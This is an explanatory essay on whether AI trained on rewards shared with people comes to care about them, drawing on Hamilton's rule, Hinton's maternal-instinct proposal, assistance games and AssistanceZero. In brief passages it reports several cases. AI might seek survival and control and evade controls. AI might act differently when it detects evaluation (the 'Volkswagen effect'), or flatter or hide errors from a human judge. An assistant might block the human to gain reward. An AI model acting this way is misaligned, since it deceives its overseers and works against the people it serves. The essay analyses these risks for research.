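# Whether AI Trained on a Reward Shared with Humans Comes to Care About Them

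## The proposal and the ideas it rests on

Kin selection is the process by which natural selection favours behaviour that helps an animal's relatives, who tend to carry copies of the same genes. It is a standard explanation of why parents feed their young and why worker ants raise the queen's offspring instead of their own. Some methods of training artificial intelligence (AI) give a machine a seemingly similar stake in a person's success. Engineers may score the machine and the person as one team, or they may train the machine to increase the person's own reward. If a stake in another's success led animals to care for their kin, it might also lead a machine to care for people.

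In this argument, concern means a disposition to give weight to a person's welfare for its own sake. Someone shows it by giving something up to help a person when they gain nothing else by doing so. This definition doesn't require consciousness, so a machine could have concern without feeling anything.

### A machine that cooks with a person

Suppose a machine and a person run a small kitchen. The machine chops and carries, the person cooks, and each gets one point for every meal they serve and none for anything else. After thousands of shifts, the machine has learned to hand over the onions before the cook asks, keep clear of her at the stove, and take the heavy pan when her arms are full. A visitor would call it considerate, but what has it learned to value?

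The machine learned by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward. At each step the machine takes in the situation, acts, and receives a reward, here a point or no point. The total of the rewards over time is the return, so a shift of forty meals has a return of forty. The machine acquires a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each situation. In modern systems the policy is a neural network with a very large number of adjustable values. During training, an algorithm changes those values so that actions leading to a higher return become more likely. After training, the engineers put the machine to work in real kitchens. In this stage, called deployment, usually nobody computes the reward any more, and the machine acts according to the policy it already has.

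So the return shapes the policy, but the policy need not represent the return. Several different policies would serve the same forty meals. One has the goal of serving meals and treats the cook as it treats the oven, as equipment that works better when kept in good condition. Another gives some weight to her welfare for its own sake. A third has no real goals, only many habits, such as passing the knife when she reaches left.

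To tell them apart one needs a moment when they would act differently. Say the cook burns her hand ten minutes before closing, with one order left that the machine could finish alone. Fetching cold water loses a point and wins nothing back, because the shift ends before the burn can slow her down. A machine with concern for her fetches the water, and a machine that values only meals plates the order. If no training shift ever contained such a moment, forty meals a night is no evidence either way. If many did, that is worse, since the reward would have favoured plating the order. (With a return that runs over many shifts the burn costs meals tomorrow, and then even the machine that values only meals has a reason to fetch water.)

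### Hamilton's rule

The biological half of the analogy has an exact form. In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out when a trait that makes an animal help another at its own expense will spread:

rb > c

The term c is the reproductive success the helper loses, and b is the reproductive success the recipient gains. The remaining term, r, is relatedness. CSHL Press' *Hamilton's Rule*, a note to a textbook on evolution, defines it as the weight that kin selection gives to helping relatives compared with helping oneself.

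The derivation in the note is short. Let Z be how strongly an animal has the helping trait, and N the average of the same trait among its neighbours. Helping costs the animal C per unit of Z, and its neighbours' help brings in B per unit of N, so its fitness is

W = 1 − CZ + BN

Selection raises the average of a trait Z when Z has a positive covariance with fitness W. That covariance equals −C·var(Z) + B·cov(Z, N). Dividing by var(Z) shows that the trait spreads when B·cov(Z, N)/var(Z) exceeds C. The ratio cov(Z, N)/var(Z) is r, which measures how well an animal's own trait predicts its neighbours'. It is high when helpers live among helpers, and the most important reason they would is common descent.

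For full siblings, r is one half. If their parents are unrelated, two genes drawn at random from the same place in the genome, one from each sibling, have a one-quarter chance of being copies of a single ancestral gene. Without inbreeding, r is twice that chance. If a bird gives up one chick of its own (c = 1) to help its full sister raise three more (b = 3), rb is 1.5, which is greater than c, so the helping trait spreads. If the help yields only one extra chick, rb falls to 0.5 and selection works against the trait. If the bird helps a cousin instead, r is one eighth, and three extra chicks are not enough for the trait to spread.

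The bird does not do this arithmetic itself. In *Expanded Social Fitness and Hamilton’s Rule for Kin, Kith, and Kind* (2011), the evolutionary biologist David Queller distinguishes inclusive fitness, which is an accounting method, from kin selection, which is a process in the world. Inclusive fitness adds an animal's effects on its own reproduction to its effects on the reproduction of others, weighted by r. Biologists may describe animals as if they maximised this total, and the description predicts behaviour well, but it leaves open what motivates the animal.

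Biologists distinguish between ultimate and proximate explanations of behaviour. The ultimate explanation is the selection pressure that made a behaviour common, and the proximate explanation is the cue, feeling or habit that produces it in the individual. For example, a bird may feed whatever gapes in its nest. The gaping chicks are nearly always its own, so this cue leads it to feed its own young without working out which chicks are related to it. But if a cuckoo lays an egg in the nest, the bird will feed the cuckoo's chick.

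Training has the same two layers. The return explains why a policy has its tendencies, and some mechanism in the network produces the action. A mother's love is a proximate mechanism directed at her child, not at the copies of her genes that explain why she has it. If selection for gene copies could produce an animal that cares about a child, training for a score could conceivably produce a machine that cares about a cook. But selection also produced the gaping-beak rule, and the forty meals fit that kind of mechanism just as well.

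### Three places for the human in the return

"Shared reward" covers arrangements that give the machine very different stakes in the person. What separates them is how the person enters the number.

In the kitchen example, the human and the machine produce meals together. The machine's reward is a single score for their joint result, regardless of what each put in or got out. Game theorists would call this a common-payoff game because both players receive the same payoff from every outcome, so neither can gain points at the other's expense. But the cook also has sore feet, wages and a train to catch, and these affect the score only if they change the number of meals.

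Biology also has a parallel for this arrangement in what Queller calls kith selection, which favours help between partners who need not be related. In a lichen, for example, an alga and a fungus live together, and one supplies carbon and the other nitrogen. The giver benefits only from what the partner does in return. Kin selection, by contrast, can favour help to a relative who never returns it, as when insect workers help their queen. In this respect the kitchen looks more like kith selection than kin selection, because a cook who can no longer cook adds nothing to the team score.

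The human may instead be the beneficiary, meaning that the machine's return is the person's own payoff. For the cook, that is what the evening was worth to her, including her rest and her unburned hand as well as the meals, so fetching the water now raises the machine's return. An assistance game formalizes this arrangement: the human's reward function determines the reward for both parties, and only the human knows that function at the start. Outside a formal model, somebody has to find a measurable proxy for how the evening went for her, and the machine trains on that.

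The human can instead be the judge. At closing time the cook gives the machine a mark out of ten, and that mark is the return. Chatbot developers use a method of this kind, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare answers and the machine is trained to produce the kind they prefer. The judge's welfare affects the return only through her verdict. A better evening will usually raise the mark, but the machine can also raise it by flattering her or by hiding a broken plate at the bottom of the bin, where she does not look.

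Real systems mix these arrangements. An assistant's user may judge it in training and, if things go well, benefit from it afterwards. Even so, a result from one arrangement does not carry over to another without further argument, because a machine could be an excellent teammate and have no stake in its partner's life outside the task.

### Hinton's mothers

Geoffrey Hinton made the best-known call for machines with something like a parent's concern in August 2025 at Ai4, an industry conference in Las Vegas. Hinton received the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for foundational work on neural networks, and he left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. According to Matt Egan of CNN, in *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive*, Hinton argued that keeping AI submissive will fail because systems much smarter than people will find ways around the controls. He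 expects any capable agent, whatever its task, to develop the subgoals of staying alive and getting more control. The only case he knows of in which a less intelligent party controls a more intelligent one is "a mother being controlled by her baby" (Rogelberg, 2025, in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*). He therefore proposed that developers build "maternal instincts" into AI. Egan reports that Hinton was not clear on how to do this technically but called it critical that researchers work on it.

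Hinton makes the link to evolution most plainly in a December 2025 interview, *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover* (Zhao, 2025). He says evolution put a huge amount of work into letting the baby control the mother. She cannot bear the sound of its crying, hormones act on her, she gets rewards for being nice to it, and "she genuinely cares about the baby". Engineers would do for the machine what evolution did for the mother. Nearly everything on that list is a proximate mechanism, but the items are not equally good models, and only the last, genuine caring, is concern. Crying is a signal, and a machine that had learned only to make it stop would have every reason to quiet the baby but no particular reason to feed it, like the machine that trains on the cook's mark out of ten.

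Hinton has kept to the idea in 2026. BetaKit reports that he told a conference in Toronto that people must make AIs "care more about us than they do about themselves", and called the proposal "the best I can do here, so far". In Hamilton's rule, this would mean a weight above one, which is more than kinship supplies. A mother's relatedness to her child is one half, and even between identical twins it is only one. A mother may still love her child more than herself, since a feeling need not match the relatedness that explains it. A designer can write any weight into a reward. Engineered relatedness is a convenient name for such a weight on another party's payoff, and "inclusive reward" is one attempt to apply the biological formula to machines.

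In October 2026, at the Starmus science festival in Tenerife, Hinton addressed the worry that an AI able to rewrite its own code might remove its concern for people. ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026) reports his answer that a mother might wish to sleep when her baby cries, but she would not want to lose her maternal instinct because she knows that losing it would hurt the child. The argument is sound but limited. Caring about someone gives an agent a reason to keep caring, which explains how concern might survive once it exists, but not how to produce it. IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (2026) notes that the proposal is still theoretical and that researchers have no reliable way to make future superintelligent systems put human safety first.

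The mother-and-baby model has critics. Fei-Fei Li, another pioneer of the field, told CNN that it was "the wrong way to frame it" and asked for AI that preserves human dignity and agency, which people would have little of in the role of a baby. Emmett Shear, who runs the AI alignment company Softmax, preferred collaborative relationships between people and machines. Harrison Dupré argues in *The “Godfather of AI” Has a Bizarre Plan to Save Humanity* that science does not support the notion of a maternal instinct, because many women feel no immediate bond with their infant and research keeps finding that mothers often learn the bond over time. This is a stronger objection to the word "instinct" than to the proposal. If parents come to care partly by looking after a child, it is slightly easier to imagine that training could lead an AI to care, although a machine lacks the brain that pregnancy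 and parenthood alter in parents.

Hinton does not propose shared-return training. He wants AI to have a concern for people like a mother's, and says he doesn't know how to produce it. Training a machine on a return it shares with people is one possible method, but it might not produce that concern. In *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026), he says of present systems that "their main concern is to achieve whatever goal you give them". In the kitchen, that would make meals the machine's main concern and the cook a means to them. Even that assumes the machine learned the goal its designers intended.

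### The argument in four premises

The case for expecting concern from a shared return comes down to four claims:

1. A shared return is to a machine what relatedness is to an animal.
2. Training on such a return produces concern, as opposed to a set of habits that happen to score well.
3. The concern is for the person and not for the score.
4. It lasts when the machine leaves the training game.

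The second and third claims are worth separating because they fail in different ways, even though a machine that cares only about the score has no concern at all by the strict definition above. A bundle of habits may break down in a new kitchen, while a machine that competently pursues meals will keep pursuing them there, even if that leaves the cook worse off.

The argument fails if any of the four claims is false, though machines might still come to care about people by some other route. Someone who gives each claim an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all four together about 41 per cent.

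Whether a shared return is like relatedness depends on the human's role. A beneficiary's payoff counts directly in the return, as a relative's reproduction counts in Hamilton's tally, while a co-producer's payoff counts only through its effect on the work. The biology behind the second claim is disputed. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of AI, objects that concern in animals arose from particular features of their evolution that training need not repeat. The claim about the person and the score depends on cases like the burned hand, where the person's interests and the score diverge.

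The claim that this care lasts beyond training is the hardest to check. In deployment the machine no longer earns points, it may be far more capable than it was in training, and the cook is a stranger. ABC Color reports that Hinton also warns of a "Volkswagen effect", named after the carmaker that rigged its emissions tests, in which a system that detects an evaluation may change its behaviour to pass. A machine that fetches the water during a test could therefore still plate the order in deployment.

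## Relatedness as a weight on another's payoff

Hamilton's rule sets the helper's cost against the relative's benefit, discounted by r. An engineer can put the same trade-off into a reward. If M is the machine's own payoff and H is the human's, the reward is

R = αM + βH

Only the ratio of β to α affects which action is best, because doubling both weights doubles every reward. For kin the weights are 1 and r, so the ratio between full siblings is one half. A team that adds up its members' payoffs has weights of 1 and 1. In an assistance game the weights are 0 and 1, so any loss to the machine's own payoff from helping does not lower its reward.

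Economists model altruism in much the same way. In *Comparative statics of altruism and spite*, Milchtaich (2012) has each player maximise its own payoff plus r times everyone else's, and notes that biologists use a similar expression for an animal among equally related kin. He also gives a more general formula, (1 − r)h + rf, where h is the player's own payoff and f can be anything that depends on what the players do, such as the amount of some public good. At r = 1, only f is left.

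The kitchen's team score is an f of this kind. It counts meals, and neither the cook's payoff nor the machine's has to appear in it, so it shouldn't be treated as a team with weights of 1 and 1. In the burned-hand example, suppose the machine's own payoff is one point per meal. The cook earns an hourly wage and doesn't mind about the last order, and the cold water would spare her pain that is as bad to her as losing five points. Fetching the water lowers the machine's payoff, M, by 1 and raises the cook's, H, by 5.

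| Arrangement | Machine's reward | Change if it fetches the water |
|---|---|---|
| Kin, with r = 1/2 | M + H/2 | −1 + 2.5 = +1.5 |
| Summed team | M + H | −1 + 5 = +4 |
| Assistance | H | +5 |
| Bare team score | Meals served | −1 |

Only the bare score favours plating the order. It is also the easiest to collect, because a counter at the kitchen door can record meals. The other three require someone to put a number on the cook's pain.

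### A prisoner's dilemma with a weight

The prisoner's dilemma shows how large the weight has to be for players to help each other. Two players each decide whether to help the other. Helping lowers the helper's payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 3. If both help, each gets 2, and if neither does, each gets 0. But whatever the other player does, a player gets 1 more by not helping, so two players who count only their own payoffs will both withhold help. This is a mixed-motive game, meaning that the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict.

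Now suppose each player adds w times the other's payoff to its own. Helping lowers the player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 3, so it changes the weighted total by 3w − 1. This change is positive when w is more than 1/3, whatever the other player does. This condition is Hamilton's rule with w in place of r.

| Who helps | w = 0 | w = 1/2 | w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 2, 2 | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
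| Only the machine | −1, 3 | 0.5, 2.5 | 2, 2 |
| Only the human | 3, −1 | 2.5, 0.5 | 2, 2 |
| Neither | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

In each cell the machine's total comes first. At w = 1/2, helping is the better choice for both players, but they still rank the outcomes differently, because if only one of them helps, each would prefer it to be the other. At w = 1, the two totals are the same in every cell, so the prisoner's dilemma has become a common-payoff game. Biologists make the same transformation. In *Competitive environments sustain costly altruism with negligible assortment of interactions*, enough relatedness turns the prisoner's dilemma into a "harmony game", where mutual cooperation is stable.

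In the table, both players give weight w to the other's payoff. This is true of full siblings, since each is related to the other by one half. A designer can write w into the machine's reward but not into a person's motives. If the machine has w = 1 and the person counts only her own payoff, the machine helps and she doesn't. Her payoff is then 3, while the machine's own payoff is −1 and its weighted total is 2, so the two no longer have a common payoff. This problem may not appear in training if a program stands in for the human, because the designer can give that program the same reward as the machine.

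Players can also reach the threshold of 1/3 without altruism. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) consider players who sign a contract before the game to keep a fraction of their own rewards and give the rest to the others. In a prisoner's dilemma with the same benefit and cost, helping becomes the better choice once both players keep less than three quarters. A player who keeps three quarters of its own reward and receives a quarter of its partner's gives the partner's reward 1/3 the weight of its own, so the two calculations agree. If n players each keep 1/n of their rewards, everyone receives an equal share of the total and has a reason to maximise it.

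The players in this scheme are self-interested. They help because they own part of what their partner earns, as a shareholder does. A woman who loves her sister and an investor who owns a third of the sister's business could have the same payoffs. So even if a machine's reward matched Hamilton's formula perfectly, we still wouldn't know whether the machine would care about humans.

A larger weight doesn't always make the players better off, either. Milchtaich shows that in some games two players who care mildly about each other earn less than two selfish ones. This happens only at unstable equilibria, roughly those where a small departure gives the players reason to depart further. In one example, two firms choose how much to produce, and the game has two equilibria, where neither firm would gain by changing its output alone. As r rises, profits rise at the stable equilibrium and fall at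 the unstable one.

### Agents with a stake in each other

*Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé, 2025) describes the closest copy of Hamilton's rule in machine learning, called the inclusive reward. The same researchers had proposed it in a 2022 workshop paper, *Inclusive Rewards as a First Step Towards Evolutionary Multi-Agent Autocurricula*. Each agent has a string of numbers as its artificial genes, and the similarity h of two agents is the share of positions where their strings match. For example, the strings 1111 and 1110 have h = 3/4. An agent's reward is its own payoff plus h times the other agent's payoff.

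The first experiment used 64 agents, one for every possible string of six genes with two variants each. Each agent played a prisoner's dilemma against every agent, including itself. The agents were Q-learners, which keep a running estimate of the reward each action brings and usually pick the action with the higher estimate. An agent could recognise its opponent but could not see the opponent's genes or remember its past moves. The agents learned to cooperate when h was greater than the cost divided by the benefit, as Hamilton's rule predicts. Without the inclusive reward, they all defected. With a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, an agent following this rule would help any agent that shares at least three of its six genes.

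In the second experiment the agents could not tell their opponents apart, so each used one strategy with everyone it met. Rosseau and colleagues placed them in eight communities of eight agents with the same genes. Cooperation was more common when there were few connections between communities, because agents then mostly met others with their own genes. In animals, staying close to the birthplace can favour helping for the same reason. Some cooperation appeared even without the inclusive reward.

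The match with Hamilton's rule follows from the reward. Helping increases that reward exactly when hb exceeds c, so any agent that learns to maximise it has to switch between helping and not helping at that point. The first experiment is more useful for showing that agents can behave exactly as the rule prescribes for relatives with nothing inside them that resembles concern. An agent's attitude to an opponent consisted only of two numbers, the rewards it expected from helping and from not helping. Neither number represented how the opponent was doing. No human took part, and these are among the simplest learners there are. Rosseau and colleagues plan to try larger neural networks in a game world with food, water and combat, where an agent would have to work out what counts as helping.

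An older project started from social psychology instead of genes. Social value orientation is a person's preference about how to divide rewards between themselves and others. *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning* (McKee, Gemp and colleagues, 2020) represents it as an angle. An agent at 0° aims to have all the reward, one at 45° aims for an equal split, and one at 90° aims for the others to have all of it. The agent trains on its own payoff minus a penalty for the gap between its target angle and the angle of the actual split.

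The penalty depends on how the group divides its rewards, not on how large they are, so this is not a weighted sum of payoffs. An agent at 45° avoids the penalty completely whether everyone has one apple or a hundred.

The agents were neural networks that played two games in groups of five, drawn from populations of 30. In Cleanup, apples stop growing unless somebody leaves the orchard to clean a river. In HarvestPatch, a patch of apples dies for good once the agents pick its last one. McKee and colleagues compared populations in which every agent had the same angle with mixed populations. The average collective returns (total rewards for the group) were:

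| Population | HarvestPatch | Cleanup |
|---|---|---|
| All at 0° | 587.6 | −9.9 |
| All at 45° | 665.9 | 1.1 |
| All at 90° | 1,552.7 | 563.8 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,167.9 | 1,938.5 |

The pure altruists earned a lot as a group but divided it unequally. On a scale where 1 means equal shares, they scored 0.29 in HarvestPatch and 0.41 in Cleanup, while the mixed populations averaging 75° scored 0.76 and 0.87. Even when every agent wants the others to have the apples, some agents have to collect them, and a few altruists did this while most worked for the group.

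The researchers looked closely at one mixed population in each game. Agents with higher angles cleaned more of the river and were more likely to spare the last apple in a patch. However, the agents behaved somewhat more selfishly than their targets called for. The idea came from research on people, but all the players were programs.

Butler and Egerstedt (2025), in *Hamilton's Rule for Enabling Altruism in Multi-Agent Systems*, instead build the weight into the rule that steers each robot while it operates. A robot's "fitness" is its progress towards its goal, and its relatedness to another robot is the importance of the other's task divided by the importance of its own. This ratio can be greater than 1.

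In one of Butler and Egerstedt's simulations, two robots have to swap places while keeping their distance from each other. If both head straight for their goals, they get stuck. When their tasks are equally important, the altruism rule breaks the deadlock. When one robot's task matters less, that robot backs away from its own goal and takes the longer detour. In another simulation, with eight robots, one had an importance of a million, another a thousand and the rest one. All the others changed course to keep out of the most important robot's way.

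*Cooperative Risk-Aware Exploration in Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems Using Algorithmic Altruism* (Butler, Certório and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to four robots exploring hazardous ground. Each robot plans a short route that should gather information, avoid ground its teammates cover and limit its own risk. It then adds its teammates' scores to its own, weighting each score by that teammate's value relative to its own value. In one simulation, two robots had a value of 40 and two had a value of 15. The lower-value robots therefore weighted a higher-value teammate's score at about 2.7, and the higher-value robots weighted a lower-value teammate's score at about 0.4.

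The researchers ran 50 trials with five configurations of robots. The altruistic robots reduced uncertainty about the map roughly as well as selfish ones and stayed further apart. In the configurations with high or mixed values, they also lowered the team's value-weighted risk, which counts danger to a higher-value robot more heavily. They did this partly by having the lower-value robots explore closer to the hazards. The planner also worked on real wheeled robots. Neither robot project had a human on the team. A person on such a team would be safer than the machines only if its designers assigned her a higher value.

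These robots do accept losses to further others' goals, and the weight applies as long as the steering rule or planner runs. This works because the designers can write every robot's goal as a formula, but nobody has such a formula for the cook's goals.

### How the weight differs from relatedness

*The inclusive fitness controversy* describes biological relatedness (r), benefit and cost as population statistics, defined with reference to a particular trait. Hamilton's rule gives the condition under which that trait spreads. The inequality with the designer's weight has the same form, but it gives the condition under which helping earns a single learner more reward.

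Biologists also measure relatedness relative to the population average, so that an average stranger has an r of zero. The artificial genes of Rosseau and colleagues have no such baseline. With two variants per gene, two agents picked at random from the 64 match at about half of their positions. Their h is therefore about one half, and each would accept a loss of up to half the other's gain in order to help it. A biologist would call the two agents unrelated. So even the scheme that follows biology most closely gives near-strangers the same weight that Hamilton's rule gives full siblings.

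Calling any such reward "inclusive fitness" raises a further objection. Okasha and Martens used a formula for relatives that adds r times the partner's whole payoff to one's own. *Extending the range of additivity in using inclusive fitness* replies that this is a simple weighted sum, which differs from Hamilton's quantity. According to *Kin and multilevel selection in social evolution*, inclusive fitness counts only the effects on others that the animal itself causes.

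The weighted sum and inclusive fitness give different totals in the prisoner's dilemma. If both players help and the weight is 1/2, the weighted sum is 2 + 1 = 3. Inclusive fitness counts only the effects of the player's own act, which took 1 point from the player and gave the partner 3, so it is −1 + 1.5 = 0.5, measured from a baseline of zero. The other 2.5 points came from the partner's decision to help. Since they don't depend on what the player does, they don't affect which action is better, and under both definitions helping is better when the weight is above 1/3. The two definitions can disagree about which action is better when the effects of the players' acts don't simply add up.

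The difference may matter more during learning. A machine that gets credit for everything its partner achieves receives a high reward whenever the partner does well, even if the machine did nothing useful. In the kitchen, a machine paired with a very fast cook could get credit for forty meals a night while doing little.

A machine's "own payoff" is also less natural than an animal's. An animal has some number of offspring whether or not anyone counts them, but the designer defines M. The kitchen machine has no children or wages, so giving it a separate interest and then weighing the cook's against it would create a conflict that the job doesn't require. The engineer has an advantage over natural selection here, because Hamilton's tally always counts an animal's own reproduction at 1, while an engineer can set the weight on M to zero.

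The engineered weight also sits in the training signal and not in the agent. A bird doesn't carry r in its head either, but two sisters that move to another forest still share the same genes, and selection continues to act on their descendants. Engineers can change the machine's weight to any number before the next training run, and it disappears when they stop computing the reward. After that, any stake the machine has in the cook has to come from what training left in its policy.

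### Conflict among kin and unity among clones

Most relatives have an r below 1, so their interests can conflict. Rosseau and colleagues derive two conditions for cooperation from their reward, c < hb and hc < b. The first shows when help is worth giving. They set the second aside because it follows from the first, but it is still useful because it shows when help is worth receiving, after accounting for the helper's cost.

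Suppose help gives the recipient a benefit of 3 and the weight is 1/2, as between full siblings. Giving help is worthwhile if the helper loses less than 1.5, and receiving it is worthwhile if the helper loses less than 6. Between those limits, the recipient does better if the help is given and the helper does better by refusing. Two chicks in a nest have this conflict when food is short. Each chick's own gain has a weight of 1 and its full sister's has a weight of 1/2, so selection favours grabbing a morsel unless the sister would gain more than twice as much from it. As the weight rises, the two limits move closer together, and at a weight of 1 both are 3 and the siblings no longer conflict.

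The nearest biological equivalent of a common-payoff game is therefore a group of clones, or the cells of a single body, rather than a family. Apart from mutations, the cells of a body carry the same genes, so r between them is 1, and they cooperate more thoroughly than siblings do. Enormous numbers of them also die in ways that benefit the rest of the body. When a human hand forms in the womb, for example, the cells between the fingers die, which leaves the fingers separate. Some aphids reproduce by cloning and produce soldiers that attack predators and often die doing so. Selection can favour this because the survivors carry the same genes as the soldier that died.

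Nothing in this arrangement protects the individual part. A body keeps a cell only while it is useful and loses little by replacing it. A team score can put the cook in the same position. If sending her home with her burned hand and bringing in a rested cook would produce more meals, doing so would raise the score. Sharing all her interests in the game with the machine doesn't protect her, because the cells of a body share all their interests too and are still replaced.

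Adding the human's payoff, H, to the reward with a weight of 1 helps her because her pain then lowers the reward. But it still allows trades in which she loses. If the machine's own payoff, M, rises by 6 when hers falls by 5, the summed reward rises by 1. An assistance game excludes that particular trade because it gives M no weight.

Identical twins have an r of 1 and are often devoted to each other, so full relatedness doesn't rule out care. Skin cells in the same body also have an r of 1, so relatedness can't explain why twins care about each other and skin cells don't. Twins are separate animals with brains that can form attachments, and they probably love each other with the same feelings as ordinary siblings. Those feelings evolved among relatives who mostly weren't clones and whose interests partly conflicted. A designer who raises the weight to 1 removes the conflict between the machine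 and the person, but still has to find out what kind of mechanism training has produced.

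## Assistance games: the human's payoff as the machine's objective

A designer who gives the human's payoff all the weight still has to specify that payoff. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) made this problem part of the game in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, where the robot has to learn from the human's actions what her reward depends on.

The name comes from inverse reinforcement learning, an older technique for finding a reward function under which a person's observed actions would have been the best available. Later researchers mostly call the cooperative version an assistance game.

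### The elements of the game

The formal definition has these parts:

- S is the set of possible states of the world, such as where the pans, the food and the cook are.
- Aᴴ and Aᴿ are the actions open to the human and the robot.
- T gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and both players' actions.
- Θ is the set of possible reward parameters. Each value θ in it describes one way the human's preferences might be.
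- R is the reward function. It assigns a number to each combination of a state, a human action, a robot action and a θ.
- P₀ gives the probability of each starting state and each θ.
- γ, a number from 0 to 1, is the discount factor. Below 1, it makes later rewards count for less.

The game starts with a state and a θ drawn at random from P₀. Both players know P₀, but only the human sees θ. At each step, the human and the robot see the state, choose their actions and receive the same reward R, then see each other's actions. The robot's policy can use the whole history of states and actions, but not θ or past rewards, which could reveal θ.

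The shared payoff leads the human to teach and the machine to learn, even though R has no term that rewards either. Suppose the cook likes her onions chopped finely, and the machine assigns equal probability to coarse and fine. The machine's work counts towards her reward, so she loses reward if it guesses wrong. Spending a minute chopping one onion slowly where the machine can see improves every later onion. The machine also benefits from watching, since a more accurate belief about θ raises its expected reward.

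Finding the best pair of policies is extremely hard in most cooperative games with private information, because each player has to reason about everything the other might have seen. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, because θ is the only private information here, the robot can play optimally by tracking only the current state and its belief, meaning the probability it gives to each possible θ. The proof assumes that the players can agree on their policies before the human sees θ, which a designer can arrange for two programs but not for a robot and a stranger.

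Economists study a similar problem when an employer designs pay for an employee with desires of their own. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that a robot need not have desires of its own, so all misalignment in their model comes from what the robot doesn't know. Their robot is defined that way, but a trained network might have desires of its own.

### Wanting her to have coffee

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that the robot should learn the human's reward function but not adopt it as its own. Its single fixed objective should be to increase the human's reward. In their example, a person's behaviour in the morning often reveals a desire for coffee. A robot that adopted this desire would want coffee too, and would compete with her for the last cup in the pot. With the fixed objective, the robot would want her to get coffee, and would use what it learned about her desire to serve that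 objective better.

Parental care has the same structure. When a mother sees that her baby wants milk, she wants the baby to have it, not to drink it herself, and she stops offering it when the baby is full. In this respect an assistance game is much closer to concern than copying someone's desires is.

### Paperclips and staples

In the 2016 paper's example, a human and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, so p paperclips and q staples are worth θp + (1 − θ)q. At first, the robot treats every θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The human goes first and makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot sees what she made, then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

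Suppose first that she acts as though she were alone. She makes two staples if θ is below one half and two paperclips if it is above. She might make one of each only if θ is exactly one half, since all her options are then equally good. A robot that expects this behaviour and sees two staples concludes that θ is below one half, or one quarter on average, and makes 90 staples. If it sees one of each, it concludes that θ is one half and makes 50 of each, which is worth 50, while 90 of one kind would be worth 45.

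Now suppose she knows how the robot will respond. She should compare what the two of them will make together.

| She makes | The robot makes | Value of the total | Value at θ = 0.49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 90 staples | 92(1 − θ) | 46.92 |
| 1 of each | 50 of each | 51θ + 51(1 − θ) = 51 | 51 |
| 2 paperclips | 90 paperclips | 92θ | 45.08 |

Making one of each beats making two staples when 51 > 92(1 − θ), or θ > 41/92. It beats making two paperclips when 51 > 92θ, or θ < 51/92. She should therefore make one of each, to signal a mixed preference, when θ is between about 0.446 and 0.554. The robot's replies are still its best ones when she follows this rule, so neither player gains by changing policy alone.

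At θ = 0.49 she slightly prefers staples. Making two staples earns her 1.02 from her own work, while making one of each item earns her 1. But if she makes two staples, the robot makes 90 staples, and the total payoff is 46.92 instead of 51. Averaged over all values of θ, acting as though she were alone lowers the total payoff by only about 0.27 out of 69. Only people with mixed preferences lose anything, and they can lose almost 5.

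Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested teaching in a simulated navigation task. A program standing in for the human steered a robot around a grid in which some areas were worth more than others, and the robot then had to collect reward from a random starting point. An "expert" demonstration went straight to the best spot and stayed there, while an instructive one also visited other good areas, so the robot learned more about which areas were valuable. Across 500 randomly drawn reward functions, robots shown instructive demonstrations did better on every measure.

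### When the human leaves

The paperclip game has a learning phase, in which the players take turns, and a deployment phase, in which the robot acts alone. The robot gets no more evidence about θ during deployment, so it does best by acting on the average of the values it still considers possible. If it had inferred that θ was below one third because the human made two staples, it would act as though θ were one sixth.

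Without new evidence, the robot also can't correct a mistake. If it worked for ten rounds after seeing the person with θ = 0.49 make two staples, she would lose about 41 because of a choice that gained her 0.02.

This robot works unsupervised for the benefit of someone who isn't there, as proponents of the argument from kinship hope a real machine would. But it does so by definition, because the game scores it by her reward until the end. A neural network trained in such a game isn't guaranteed to do the same, because only its policy carries over into deployment.

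### AssistanceZero

For years researchers solved assistance games only in toy settings, with about ten possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built a much larger one in a simulated version of the video game Minecraft. A human and an assistant build a house together in a space 11 blocks long, 10 wide and 10 high, and only the human can see the blueprint. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible blueprints and over 20,000 possible actions, although only a small share of the actions are valid at any moment. Both players gain a point for each correct change to a block and lose a point for each incorrect one, whoever makes it.

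The researchers first tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. An assistant that doesn't know the blueprint mostly places blocks wrongly at first, so the PPO assistant learned to build almost nothing. In one attempt to fix this, the researchers rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks. They warn that this is no longer an assistance game and could be dangerous, since the assistant might gain by stopping the human from building so that it could place the blocks itself. Even with this change and an added incentive to place correct blocks, the assistant built only about 7 per cent of the house.

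AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, the program that reached superhuman strength at Go and chess by searching through possible moves. A neural network uses the history of the game to predict four things: which actions look promising, how much reward is still to come, which block belongs in each position, and what the human will do next. The assistant uses these predictions to simulate how the game might continue and pick an action. After each batch of games, the researchers update the network so that its predictions match what happened and the actions it rates as promising match those the search chose.

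Training takes far more games than people could play, so the assistant practises with a simulated partner. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight such partners. Two learned by reinforcement learning to build as well as possible, and finished about 96 per cent of a house in five minutes, compared with 42 per cent for real people. Three learned to imitate recordings of five people, and built too slowly. The last three combined imitation with planning and built at close to human speed. Assistants trained with these last three were the best, and those trained with the near-perfect builders were the worst.

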